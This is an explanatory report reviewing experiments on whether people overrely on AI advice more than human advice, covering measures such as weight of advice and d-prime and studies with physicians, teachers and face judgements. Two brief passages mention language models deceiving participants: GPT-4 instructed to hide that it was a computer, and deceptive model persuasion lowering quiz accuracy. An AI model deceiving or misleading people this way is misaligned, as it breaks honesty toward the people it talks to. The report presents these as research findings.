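# Overreliance on AI teammates compared with human teammates, and how trust carries over between AI systems

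## Trust, reliance and how overreliance is measured

People now take advice from AI systems about medical images, computer code, money and personal problems, and some of that advice is wrong. Overreliance means accepting advice or output that is wrong, or delegating a task when one should not. It also happens between people, as when a junior doctor defers to a mistaken consultant or an investor to a mistaken friend. Researchers have tried to find out whether people accept mistakes from an AI that they would question in a person and, if so, why.

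To compare responses to AI and human advice, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but some physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Two physicians could therefore see the same X-ray with the same wrong diagnosis and differ only in whether they had read that it came from an AI or a radiologist.

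The label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses, but wrong advice made them much less accurate. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine did about 38% better. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

This case raises two questions. The first is whether overreliance is specific to AI or whether people tend to follow advice from any source. The second is whether trust carried over from other AI systems is one of its causes. Someone who has had good answers from one chatbot may therefore trust the next AI they meet, but judge each new colleague on that colleague's own record. The X-ray experiment addresses only the first question, and it is evidence against overreliance being specific to AI in this task.

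### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Trust is a person's expectation that another party will help them reach a goal under uncertainty. This definition comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper on trust in automation, and it is the starting point for the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people who work alongside AI. Philosophers dispute whether people can trust a machine in the full sense or only rely on it, but researchers use this less demanding definition in their experiments. They usually measure trust by asking people to rate it.

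Reliance is acting on another party's advice or output. Trust contributes to reliance, but people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Somebody with no better option may rely on a system they distrust.

In practice, how much people say they trust advice can differ from how much they rely on it. Gaube and colleagues' radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, on a scale that included a question about trust, but the advice affected their diagnoses no less. In a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants reported lower trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. *In human–machine trust,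 humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier studies in which trust ratings and behaviour differed, but also cites work in which they agreed closely. A survey showing that people trust AI more or less than humans therefore doesn't establish which adviser's mistakes they would follow.

### The four outcomes of advice

When a question has a known answer, advice is either right or wrong and a person either follows it or rejects it.

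| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Underreliance, the opposite error, is rejecting correct advice. A person who follows everything an AI recommends will show no underreliance but a great deal of overreliance. Counting how often people agree with an adviser doesn't distinguish agreement with correct advice from agreement with incorrect advice.

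Even the table doesn't show what the person would have answered alone. If a doctor has already settled on the wrong diagnosis and the AI then suggests the same one, the final answer matches the wrong advice, but the advice may have changed nothing. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when physicians saw an AI's wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In other consultations, the AI ran in the background and physicians couldn't see its suggestions, yet they made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent overreliance in the first figure could be mistakes the physicians would have made without the AI.

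For this reason, many experiments collect an answer both before and after the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20. The procedure allows a stricter count based on whether people changed their minds. Researchers can count how often people kept a right answer when the advice was wrong, and how often they switched from a wrong answer when the advice was right. Gaube and colleagues showed the advice from the start, so their experiment cannot separate physicians whom the advice misled from those who would have erred anyway. The comparison between labels is still valid, because random assignment should spread such physicians evenly across both groups.

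A more basic problem with counting wrong answers is that it can record overreliance even when a person follows the best available policy. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 60% of the time, and nothing in any single case shows which of them has erred. The person does best by always following the AI, but will then accept all of its mistakes, and each will count as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by defining reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. Overreliance then means doing so more often than an ideally rational person would with the same information. The framework treats failure to tell which recommendations to follow as a separate loss.

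This report uses "overreliance" in its more common, everyday sense of following wrong advice. But the objection to that definition applies whenever researchers compare advisers. If people correctly believe that the AI is the better adviser, they will follow more of its mistakes, even if they are no more foolish about AI than about people.

### Weight of advice

Many judgements are numbers, and there a person can go part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

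weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say a person guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an adviser says 600 km, and the person revises to 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400) = 0.25. Keeping the first guess would give 0, and adopting the adviser's figure would give 1. This measures reliance, but judging whether the person relied too much also requires the true distance. If it is 390 km, the revision made the answer worse, while if it is 580 km, the person should have relied more on the advice.

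Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with about 17,000 people. Participants moved their answers 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. How an experimenter describes an adviser is therefore enough to shift reliance considerably, apart from any effect of whether the adviser is human or machine.

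Different ways of using advice can produce the same average. A person who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30% has a mean of 0.3, the same as someone who moves three-tenths of the way towards it every time. Love and colleagues report that earlier work by Soll and Larrick found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that people mix these strategies. The difference matters for overreliance because fully adopting a few pieces of wrong advice can do more damage than moving slightly towards many.

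The formula can also produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. If the guess is 400, the advice 402 and the final answer 410, the weight of advice is 5. Researchers handle this with rules of thumb. One analysis in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for instance, drops rounds where the advice and first estimate are less than five units apart and cuts off the remaining weights at 0 and 1. The weights its 69 participants gave to two AI advisers and a human expert did not differ significantly.

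The table and the formula don't fit conversations with a chatbot well. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may accept one part of a reply and reject another, and that influence can build up over many turns without a single moment of decision. The measures work best when an experimenter has set one question with one correct answer.

### Discriminability

Some tasks ask people to sort items into two kinds, such as real and computer-generated faces, the task in an experiment by Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. Accuracy alone can mislead in such tasks, because a person who calls everything fake will get every fake face right. Discriminability is how well a person tells the two kinds apart, separately from any preference for one answer. Its standard index is d-prime:

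d-prime = z(share of fake faces called fake) − z(share of real faces called fake)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.70) is about 0.52. A d-prime of zero means the person cannot tell the two apart.

Someone who, unaided, calls 70% of fake faces fake and 30% of real faces fake has a d-prime of 0.524 − (−0.524), or about 1.05. Suppose they then blindly follow guidance that is right half the time, no better than chance, on 40% of trials and use their own judgement on the other 60%.

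- Fake faces called fake: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.
- Real faces called fake: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%.

The z-values are now about 0.305 and −0.305, so d-prime falls to about 0.61. The person has lost roughly two-fifths of their ability to tell the faces apart, although their accuracy has dropped only from 70% to 62%.

A person who merely becomes more suspicious might start to call 80% of fake faces and 42% of real faces fake. Their d-prime stays at about 1.05, but their criterion, the point at which they are willing to say "fake", has shifted. D-prime is useful for measuring overreliance because it falls when people follow worthless guidance but not when only their criterion shifts.

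Reliance is not always harmful. If the guidance were right 90% of the time and the person still followed it blindly on 40% of trials, the hit and false-alarm rates would become 78% and 22%, and d-prime would rise to about 1.54. The calculation is the same whether the guidance comes from a machine or a colleague, so coin-toss guidance would lower d-prime from 1.05 to 0.61 in either case.

### What it takes to show that overreliance is specific to AI

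An experiment with only an AI adviser can show that people overrely on the advice, but not whether they do so because it comes from AI. In a study of mammogram reading by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% even among very experienced ones. This is strong evidence that radiologists overrely on what they take to be AI. It cannot show how far the same radiologists would have followed a senior colleague who made the same errors, though Gaube and colleagues' results give reason to think they might have followed the colleague just as far.

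To show that people overrely on AI in particular, a study needs a comparison group with a human adviser, and both groups must receive the same advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with human advisers in live text conversations. The model persuaded people in 83% of cases, compared with 65% for the human advisers. But the model's messages were about four times as long and used mathematical arguments far more. The experimenters also did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, so the gap may come from better arguments rather than any special readiness to believe an AI.

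Source-label experiments remove that ambiguity. The researcher writes the advice once, then randomly assigns people to be told that it came from an AI or from a human. Any reliable difference in behaviour must then come from the description. Given what Bailey and colleagues found about expertise, the two descriptions should also imply the same level of it. Comparing an "advanced AI" with "another participant" would compare an expert with a novice. Gaube and colleagues described both CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field".

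Writing style can also reveal the source of advice, since people may recognise chatbot prose under a human name. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) addresses this by varying the displayed source and the writing style separately, while keeping the financial facts and the recommendation fixed. A test of overreliance must also include some wrong advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the X-ray experiment, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. That advice was correct, so the result suggests less underreliance, but the study did not test overreliance.

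The last requirement is to test the difference between the AI and human effects, which statisticians call an interaction. Researchers often overlook this test. Suppose wrong advice lowers scores by 0.30 in the AI group and by 0.20 in the human group, each with a standard error of 0.14. The AI effect is statistically significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.03) and the human effect is not (p ≈ 0.15). These results don't show that only the AI misled people, because the difference between the two effects is 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.20, which is well within chance (p ≈ 0.6).

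Gaube and colleagues ran this test. If physicians had followed CHEST-AI more readily than Dr. Johnson, the AI group would have scored higher when the advice was right and lower when it was wrong, which would appear as an interaction between source and accuracy. The researchers found no significant interaction in either group of physicians, but this doesn't prove that physicians relied on both sources equally. Each participant saw only two wrong suggestions, and the published standard error for radiologists is large enough that the harm from wrong advice, measured in odds, could have been more than twice as large under one label as under the other.

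### Advisers and teammates

Nearly all of these experiments concern an adviser, which makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to someone else. An AI teammate shares a task and a goal with a person. According to the National Academies' review, reliance is a sensible measure when an AI has a narrow, well-defined role, but it captures too little about teams. Team members depend on one another's actions and have to coordinate their timing. When their aims differ, they have to negotiate, and sometimes one gives something up for the good of the group.

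A radiologist who ignores CHEST-AI loses only its help. In a search party where an AI assigns the areas and people walk them, a bad assignment wastes an afternoon before anyone gets a recommendation they could accept or reject. Overreliance in such a team would more often take the form of delegation, where people leave the AI to do something that a person should have done or checked. Teammates also have time to learn each other's weak points, unlike people doing a one-off advice task.

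Gaube and colleagues' online study took 10 to 15 minutes and allowed no discussion with the supposed adviser. Jones and colleagues' study came a little closer to a working relationship, with five conversations of up to five minutes each, but its participants still dealt with an adviser. Such findings are direct evidence about how people treat advice, but applying them to a team that works together for months is an extrapolation.

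## Experiments that find overreliance specific to AI advice

Gaube and colleagues detected no difference in how readily physicians followed wrong diagnoses from a radiologist and from an AI. Other researchers have concluded from similar comparisons that people accept more mistakes from an AI, but the strength of their evidence varies a good deal. In one experiment, researchers found no average difference between AI and human guidance and based their conclusion on participants' attitudes instead. In a larger experiment, with teachers, researchers did find a difference, but only for errors in one direction.

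### Attitudes to AI and the face experiment

Pearson and colleagues showed 295 people 40 real and 40 computer-generated faces and asked them to judge whether each was real. Every face came with a line of guidance, which was wrong for half the faces. According to Lab News' *AI positive people may be more at risk of manipulation claims report*, one version of the guidance cited "100 humans with expertise in facial recognition" and the other cited an algorithm trained to classify real and synthetic faces. Both labels implied expertise, but the study compared an AI with a large panel of experts rather than with one colleague.

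The researchers chose faces that 64% to 84% of people had classified correctly in an earlier study, so the task was difficult but possible. Participants did not know how often the guidance was wrong, and they earned £5 whatever their score. The label made little difference to their answers:

| | AI guidance | Human guidance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces classified correctly | 66% | 67% | 0.32 |
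| Answers matching the guidance (of 80) | 48.4 | 46.9 | 0.37 |
| Answers matching right guidance (of 40) | 30.5 | 30.2 | not reported |
| Answers matching wrong guidance (of 40) | 17.9 | 16.7 | not reported |
| D-prime | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The fourth row comes closest to measuring overreliance. The AI group matched wrong guidance on 1.2 more faces, but this difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.8 when calculated from the published standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 fewer faces to 2.7 more, so a modest effect is still possible.

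Participants agreed with right guidance far more often than with wrong guidance. Anyone who classifies faces better than chance will do this, even if they ignore the guidance, so the pattern is not enough to show that participants used it strategically, as Pearson and colleagues suggested they did. On average, participants who said they had not used the guidance at all still matched 29.6 of the 40 right predictions and only 14.0 of the 40 wrong ones. Those who said they had always used it matched 29.6 and 20.1, so they were less selective.

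It is also unclear whether the guidance lowered accuracy overall. The researchers compared their participants' accuracy of 66% with an unaided baseline of 67% and found no significant difference. However, their description of the chosen faces gives average unaided accuracies of 71% to 73%. If that range is the right baseline, the guidance lowered accuracy under both labels.

The claim about AI comes from a second analysis. After the last face, participants completed questionnaires, scored on five-point scales, about their attitudes to AI and their trust in other people. Among people with AI guidance, d-prime was 0.19 lower for each one-point increase in favourable attitude to AI (standard error 0.07, p = 0.008). For an average member of that group, this corresponds to getting about 63% of faces right instead of 67%. Among people with human guidance, neither attitudes to AI nor trust in people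 was significantly related to d-prime.

Pearson and colleagues concluded that AI guidance "may be uniquely placed to engender biases in humans". This conclusion depends on one slope being significant in the AI group while others in the human group were not. They report no interaction test of whether the slopes differed.

Across all 295 participants, the published slope for attitudes to AI was −0.15 (standard error 0.05). If this is roughly the average of the two groups' slopes, the slope under human guidance was about −0.11 (standard error about 0.07), and the two slopes would differ by 0.08 (standard error about 0.10, p ≈ 0.4). These estimates are imprecise because the published figures are rounded, but they suggest that people with favourable attitudes to AI may have done somewhat worse under human guidance too. One possible reason is that people who worry little about AI look less hard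 for signs that a face is computer-generated, whoever is advising them.

The two questionnaires also measure different things. The AI questionnaire has a positive part about the benefits of AI and a negative part with statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Only the negative part predicted d-prime. People with fewer worries about AI therefore did worse, but they were not necessarily enthusiastic about it.

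The researchers kept only four of the 17 items in the questionnaire about people because the full set did not measure a single trait. One of the four, "My tendency to trust others is high", measures generalised trust, meaning trust in people one does not yet know. This has little to do with what somebody thinks of 100 experts in facial recognition. Asking each group how much they trusted the source named in their guidance would have given a closer comparison. Without it, the null result for trust in people is weak evidence that trust in human advisers does no harm.

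There is a hint in the data that trust in people did matter. Pearson and colleagues define a hit as a right answer under right guidance and a false alarm as a wrong answer under wrong guidance, rather than comparing how often people call fake and real faces fake. In both cases the person has agreed with the guidance. D-prime therefore measures how well people tell right guidance from wrong guidance, and it still falls when they follow guidance blindly. The averages across both groups give z(0.758) − z(0.433), or about 0.87, close to the published overall mean of 0.90.

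The criterion's meaning changes more. The researchers interpreted its average of −0.28 as a tendency to call faces real, but under their definitions it is a tendency to agree with the guidance. They also found that people more inclined to trust others had a lower criterion (b = −0.05, p = 0.03), and took this to mean that trusting people call more faces real. If the definitions are as published, trusting people followed the guidance slightly more often. That relationship appeared in the whole sample, so it does not show whether trust in people matters more when the guidance is labelled as human.

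### Teachers and wrong marks

A much larger experiment did find an average effect of the label. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had. The work contained five answers, with a checklist showing which were correct. The mark was always wrong, because either four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8 (the harsh version), or only one was correct and the fair mark was 2 (the lenient version). The teachers then gave their own mark.

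The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 marks.

| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had given the mark (p = 0.003). The headline figure, a 22% larger remaining error, is the adjusted difference divided by the average error under the human label. The adjustments account for factors such as the teachers' age, experience and usual leniency. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 marks, or about 14%. An analysis with fewer adjustments gave 0.26 marks (p = 0.022), so the effect does not depend on the full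 set of adjustments, though its exact size is uncertain.

The teachers also left much of the error uncorrected under the human label. When a harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, they were still off by 1.4 marks out of a possible 3, even though the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. Most of the error they left would have remained without any mention of AI. The AI label added to a general tendency to stay close to a mark that someone else has already given.

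For lenient marks, the label had no significant effect (p = 0.69), but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues combined both versions in one analysis, the AI label increased the remaining error significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones. The separate estimates make this result look less secure, because they differ by 0.41 marks with a standard error of about 0.28 if the two estimates are independent, which would not be significant on its own.

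The team registered the study in advance, but the public part of the registration leaves it unclear how much of this they planned. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) lists 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, with no division into harsh and lenient marks. It gives the main outcome as the distance from the first grader's mark, whereas the published study uses the distance from the fair mark. Some of the registration is not public, so the original plan may have included the division.

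The AI label made the most difference among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities, or rated their own technological literacy highly. In each of these groups, it increased the remaining error on harsh marks by 0.44 to 0.53 marks. The difference was small and not significant among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou called it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the teachers one might expect to be the most critical users of AI deferred to it most.

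These figures measure the gap between labels, so they do not show that the same teachers gave the least accurate marks overall. Some estimates for different groups also overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

The one-sided result is evidence against a simple tendency to believe machines, because teachers who trusted the AI more would also have left more of its lenient errors in place. Researchers who tested only harsh errors would have concluded that teachers overrely on AI in particular, while those who tested only lenient errors would have found no effect. If the pattern holds in real schools, students whom a machine marks too low would be worse off than students whom a colleague marks too low, with no matching benefit for those whom a machine marks too high.

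Megalokonomou's explanation is that people interpret strictness in an AI as competence but don't give a lenient AI the same credit. To test ideas of this kind, the researchers asked teachers to rate the first grader after giving their own mark. They then estimated how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. (The percentages come from separate calculations and overlap.)

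But the teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. It therefore seems unlikely that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more competent. A harsh mark may still damage an AI's reputation less than a colleague's, which would be a weaker version of the same explanation. The ratings cannot settle this, because the teachers gave them after deciding on a mark and may have adjusted them to justify that decision.

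The study is useful here mainly because the advice was clearly wrong and the teachers had everything they needed to correct it. In most marking, though, the right mark is uncertain. Each teacher marked one exercise for a hypothetical student, in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and had no chance to learn how the colleague or the AI usually marked.

### Advice against one's own judgement

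*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that used real money and a task in which nobody could know the right answer in advance. It found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to overrely on it. They followed the advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and sometimes harmed other people.

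*Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), an extended abstract by the same three researchers, describes the design. It was a version of the trust game, which economists use to study trust between strangers. Suppose the first player has €10. They can keep it or hand it to a second player, which triples it to €30. The second player then keeps all of it or returns half, so the first player ends up with nothing or €15. The players change partners every round, and the first player can see how the new partner has behaved before.

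In one round, the first player also received advice on whether to hand over the money. The researchers presented it as coming either from an expert or from an AI, a generative language model that had seen the partner's record. A control group played without advice, and their choices showed what most people would do when faced with the same record. The researchers also asked players about their own intuitions. Advice that went against both the control group's usual choice and the player's own intuition would be strongly counterintuitive.

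Suppose a partner has returned the money in every earlier round and the advice is to keep the €10. A player who follows the advice gives up a likely gain of €5, and the partner, who never saw the advice, loses the €15 they would have kept.

The published study compared AI advice with more than one kind of human advice. As Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, summarises its results, people followed ChatGPT's advice more often than human advice and even preferred it to an expert's. The comparison with an expert is the more informative one, because both labels then imply expertise. (Voorter's own simplified version of the game, with 71 participants, found no difference between ChatGPT and another participant.)

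In the X-ray and marking experiments, overreliance meant accepting a diagnosis or mark that was already wrong when the participant saw it. In the trust game, counterintuitive advice can turn out to be right, because a partner with a perfect record may still keep the money this time. Following that advice can still reasonably be called overreliance, because the players gave up their own judgement for an adviser whose record they had never seen. The term here is therefore a judgement about how players decided rather than a count of the wrong answers they accepted.

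### Separating the label from the output

The experiments described so far varied only whether the advice was labelled as AI or human. In everyday life, the content of the advice usually differs too. An AI may be more consistent, confident or fluent than a person. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, varied both the label and the content.

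The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers. The network exaggerated the small bias and classified 65% of new sets as more sad. A second group of people who learned from the same kind of answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group.

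New participants then judged 300 sets each. After each answer, they saw a partner's answer and could change their own. Some were paired with the biased network and others with people from the second group. In each case, half read that their partner was an AI and half read that it was another participant, which made four groups of 50.

| Real source | Stated source | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Increase in "more sad" answers over their own baseline |
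|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The third column shows how often people changed their answers after seeing a partner's, which depended far more on the label than on the answer's real source. Averaged across the rows, an AI label raised this rate by about 18 percentage points, while answers that really came from the AI raised it by about 3. People who saw human answers labeled as AI changed their own almost three times as often as people who saw human answers labeled as human.

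The last column shows a slower effect. It counts people's first answers to each set of faces, before they saw their partner's, so an increase means they had absorbed the partner's bias. The real source had a clear effect of about 3.5 points (p = 0.002). The label added about 2 points. Its overall effect was not significant, but people's bias grew faster over time when they believed their partner was an AI (p = 0.026). When the partner was an AI and was labeled as one, the share of "more sad" answers reached 61% in the final block of trials.

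Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learned more from the network because its answers were both more biased and less noisy than people's. A consistent bias is easier to pick up, even for someone who thinks the answers come from a human. Source-label experiments can show whether the name "AI" makes people follow a given mistake, but they don't measure any extra influence an AI has because it makes the same mistake repeatedly.

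However, the large effect of the label has a simpler explanation than a particular tendency to trust machines. Participants in the AI groups read that the algorithm "was trained to perform the task", while those in the human groups read that their partner was another participant who had already done it. They could reasonably expect a trained system to do better than another participant, but the network was only slightly better, with about 66% of sets correct compared with 63% for the people whose answers it had learned from. The rate of changed answers also includes both good and bad changes. The learned bias is closer to overreliance because it made people's own judgements systematically wrong.

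The same paper's two other main experiments extend the finding but do not compare AI with a human source. In one, people estimated the direction of moving dots and gradually took on the bias of an algorithm whose estimates were consistently too high. In the other, people who had seen AI-generated pictures of financial managers, mostly white men, became more likely to choose white men as probable financial managers. The comparison group saw abstract patterns, not pictures chosen by a biased human editor, which might have had the same effect.

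### Studies of persuasion

When participants talk to either a real chatbot or a real person, both the advisor's label and what the advisor says differ between the groups. Press reports often present such studies as evidence that people trust AI more. One example is CTV News' *People more influenced by advice from AI than fellow humans*, which covers *Should I go vegan*, a 2025 workshop paper from the University of British Columbia by Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues.

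According to UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), 33 participants pretended to be deciding whether to become vegan, buy an electric car or go to graduate school, then chatted with either GPT-4 or a human who tried to persuade them. The participants found GPT-4 more persuasive on all three topics. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to reveal that it was a computer, but almost all the participants worked it out.

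The study therefore cannot show whether knowing that they were talking to an AI made people easier to persuade. GPT-4 wrote about four times as many sentences as a human, agreed with people more often and offered practical help, such as the names of universities or vegan brands, and any of these could explain the result. The study is evidence about persuasion among a few people playing a part. It does not bear directly on overreliance, because becoming vegan is not an error and so there was no wrong advice to accept.

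Larger studies have since clarified how persuasive AI is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to conclude that language models and humans differ overall in persuasiveness, and results varied widely between studies. Newer models have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers about 16,000 conversations with 4,055 people, in which AI systems changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did, including professional political canvassers. But political attitudes, like diets, can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so we can't tell from these results whether the people who were persuaded were also misled.

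In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a language model and human persuaders who were paid for success tried to influence people's answers on a quiz. Deceptive persuasion lowered people's accuracy, which means they overrelied on the advice by accepting wrong answers. The model was more persuasive than the humans, but its advantage shrank as people encountered it repeatedly. Overreliance was therefore greater with the AI, at least at first. The difference may come from what the model wrote rather than from a greater willingness to believe a machine.

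## Experiments in which human advice is trusted or followed as much or more

In an experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they believed an AI had given it. But in many other experiments, people follow human advice at least as readily as AI advice, and they often rate human advisers and teammates more highly. Psychologists had found preferences in both directions before chatbots were widely used, and their work partly explains why the results differ.

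### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave participants a choice between a statistical model and a human forecaster for tasks such as predicting how well MBA students would do. Participants' pay depended on the accuracy of the forecaster they chose. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

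Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" for any preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better. This is underreliance, since people reject the better adviser. But people who stop using an algorithm after seeing it err will also accept fewer of its later mistakes, so the same reaction protects them from overreliance when the algorithm is bad.

In contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after receiving advice supposedly from one of the two sources. Professional forecasters were an exception, giving the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

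The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail. The kind of task matters too. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-dependent algorithm aversion*, found that people were more averse to algorithms in tasks they considered subjective than in those they considered objective. An experiment in which participants make numerical estimates without feedback therefore favours the algorithm.

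### Professionals given the same advice under two labels

Physicians in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment also received no feedback, but they still did not follow wrong diagnoses more often when the advice was labelled as AI. Radiologists had a lower opinion of advice with that label, but physicians in internal and emergency medicine did not.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with simulated personnel decisions about schoolteachers. Participants saw a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

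In the second experiment, people were also more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them unusually careful, so their results are weaker evidence of how officials usually behave. The first two experiments did not have this complication and had the same result when comparing algorithms with experts.

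### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

Both experiments compared a machine with a human expert. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compared ChatGPT with two kinds of human, and the result differed between the two.

The participants, students at the University of Osaka, read 30 Japanese news articles. Ten were written by people, ten were written by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human text and continued with text from GPT-2. For each article, the students estimated what percentage a human had written, saw an adviser's estimate and then gave a final answer. They earned more for accurate estimates but received no feedback until the end.

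In the first wave, in 2023 and 2024, 45 students received estimates from ChatGPT running GPT-4, and 42 received estimates from other students in the same session. In 2025, new groups of 42 to 47 students received advice from ChatGPT, students in the earlier wave or university linguists. The table shows how far the students moved towards the advice and how accurate the advice was. An accuracy of 72% means that the advice was off by 28 percentage points on average.

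| Wave | Adviser | Weight of advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | ChatGPT | 0.59 | 72.1% |
| 2023–24 | Fellow students | 0.33 | 71.9% |
| 2025 | Linguists | 0.55 | 69.2% |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | 0.51 | 72.2% |
| 2025 | Earlier students | 0.32 | 71.6% |

Students relied on ChatGPT much more than on other students in both waves. In 2025 they relied on linguists slightly more than on ChatGPT, although the linguists' estimates were the least accurate of all. The students didn't know that Fu and Hanaki had not paid the linguists for accuracy. If giving mediocre advice a lot of weight is a sign of overreliance, these students overrelied most clearly on human experts.

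The gap between linguists and ChatGPT is much less certain than the gap between ChatGPT and students. It is only 0.05, with just over 40 people in each group. Fu and Hanaki report it as significant (p = 0.013), but they give the sample size for their main analysis in answers rather than people. A test that treated each person's 30 answers as independent would overstate how certain the gap is.

The comparison also depends on the wave. ChatGPT's weight fell from 0.59 in the first wave to 0.51 in 2025, and the linguists' 0.55 lies between the two. Fu and Hanaki suggest that the weight fell because beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI text had changed. However, they had also moved a questionnaire about those beliefs from after the task to before it, which may have contributed to the fall.

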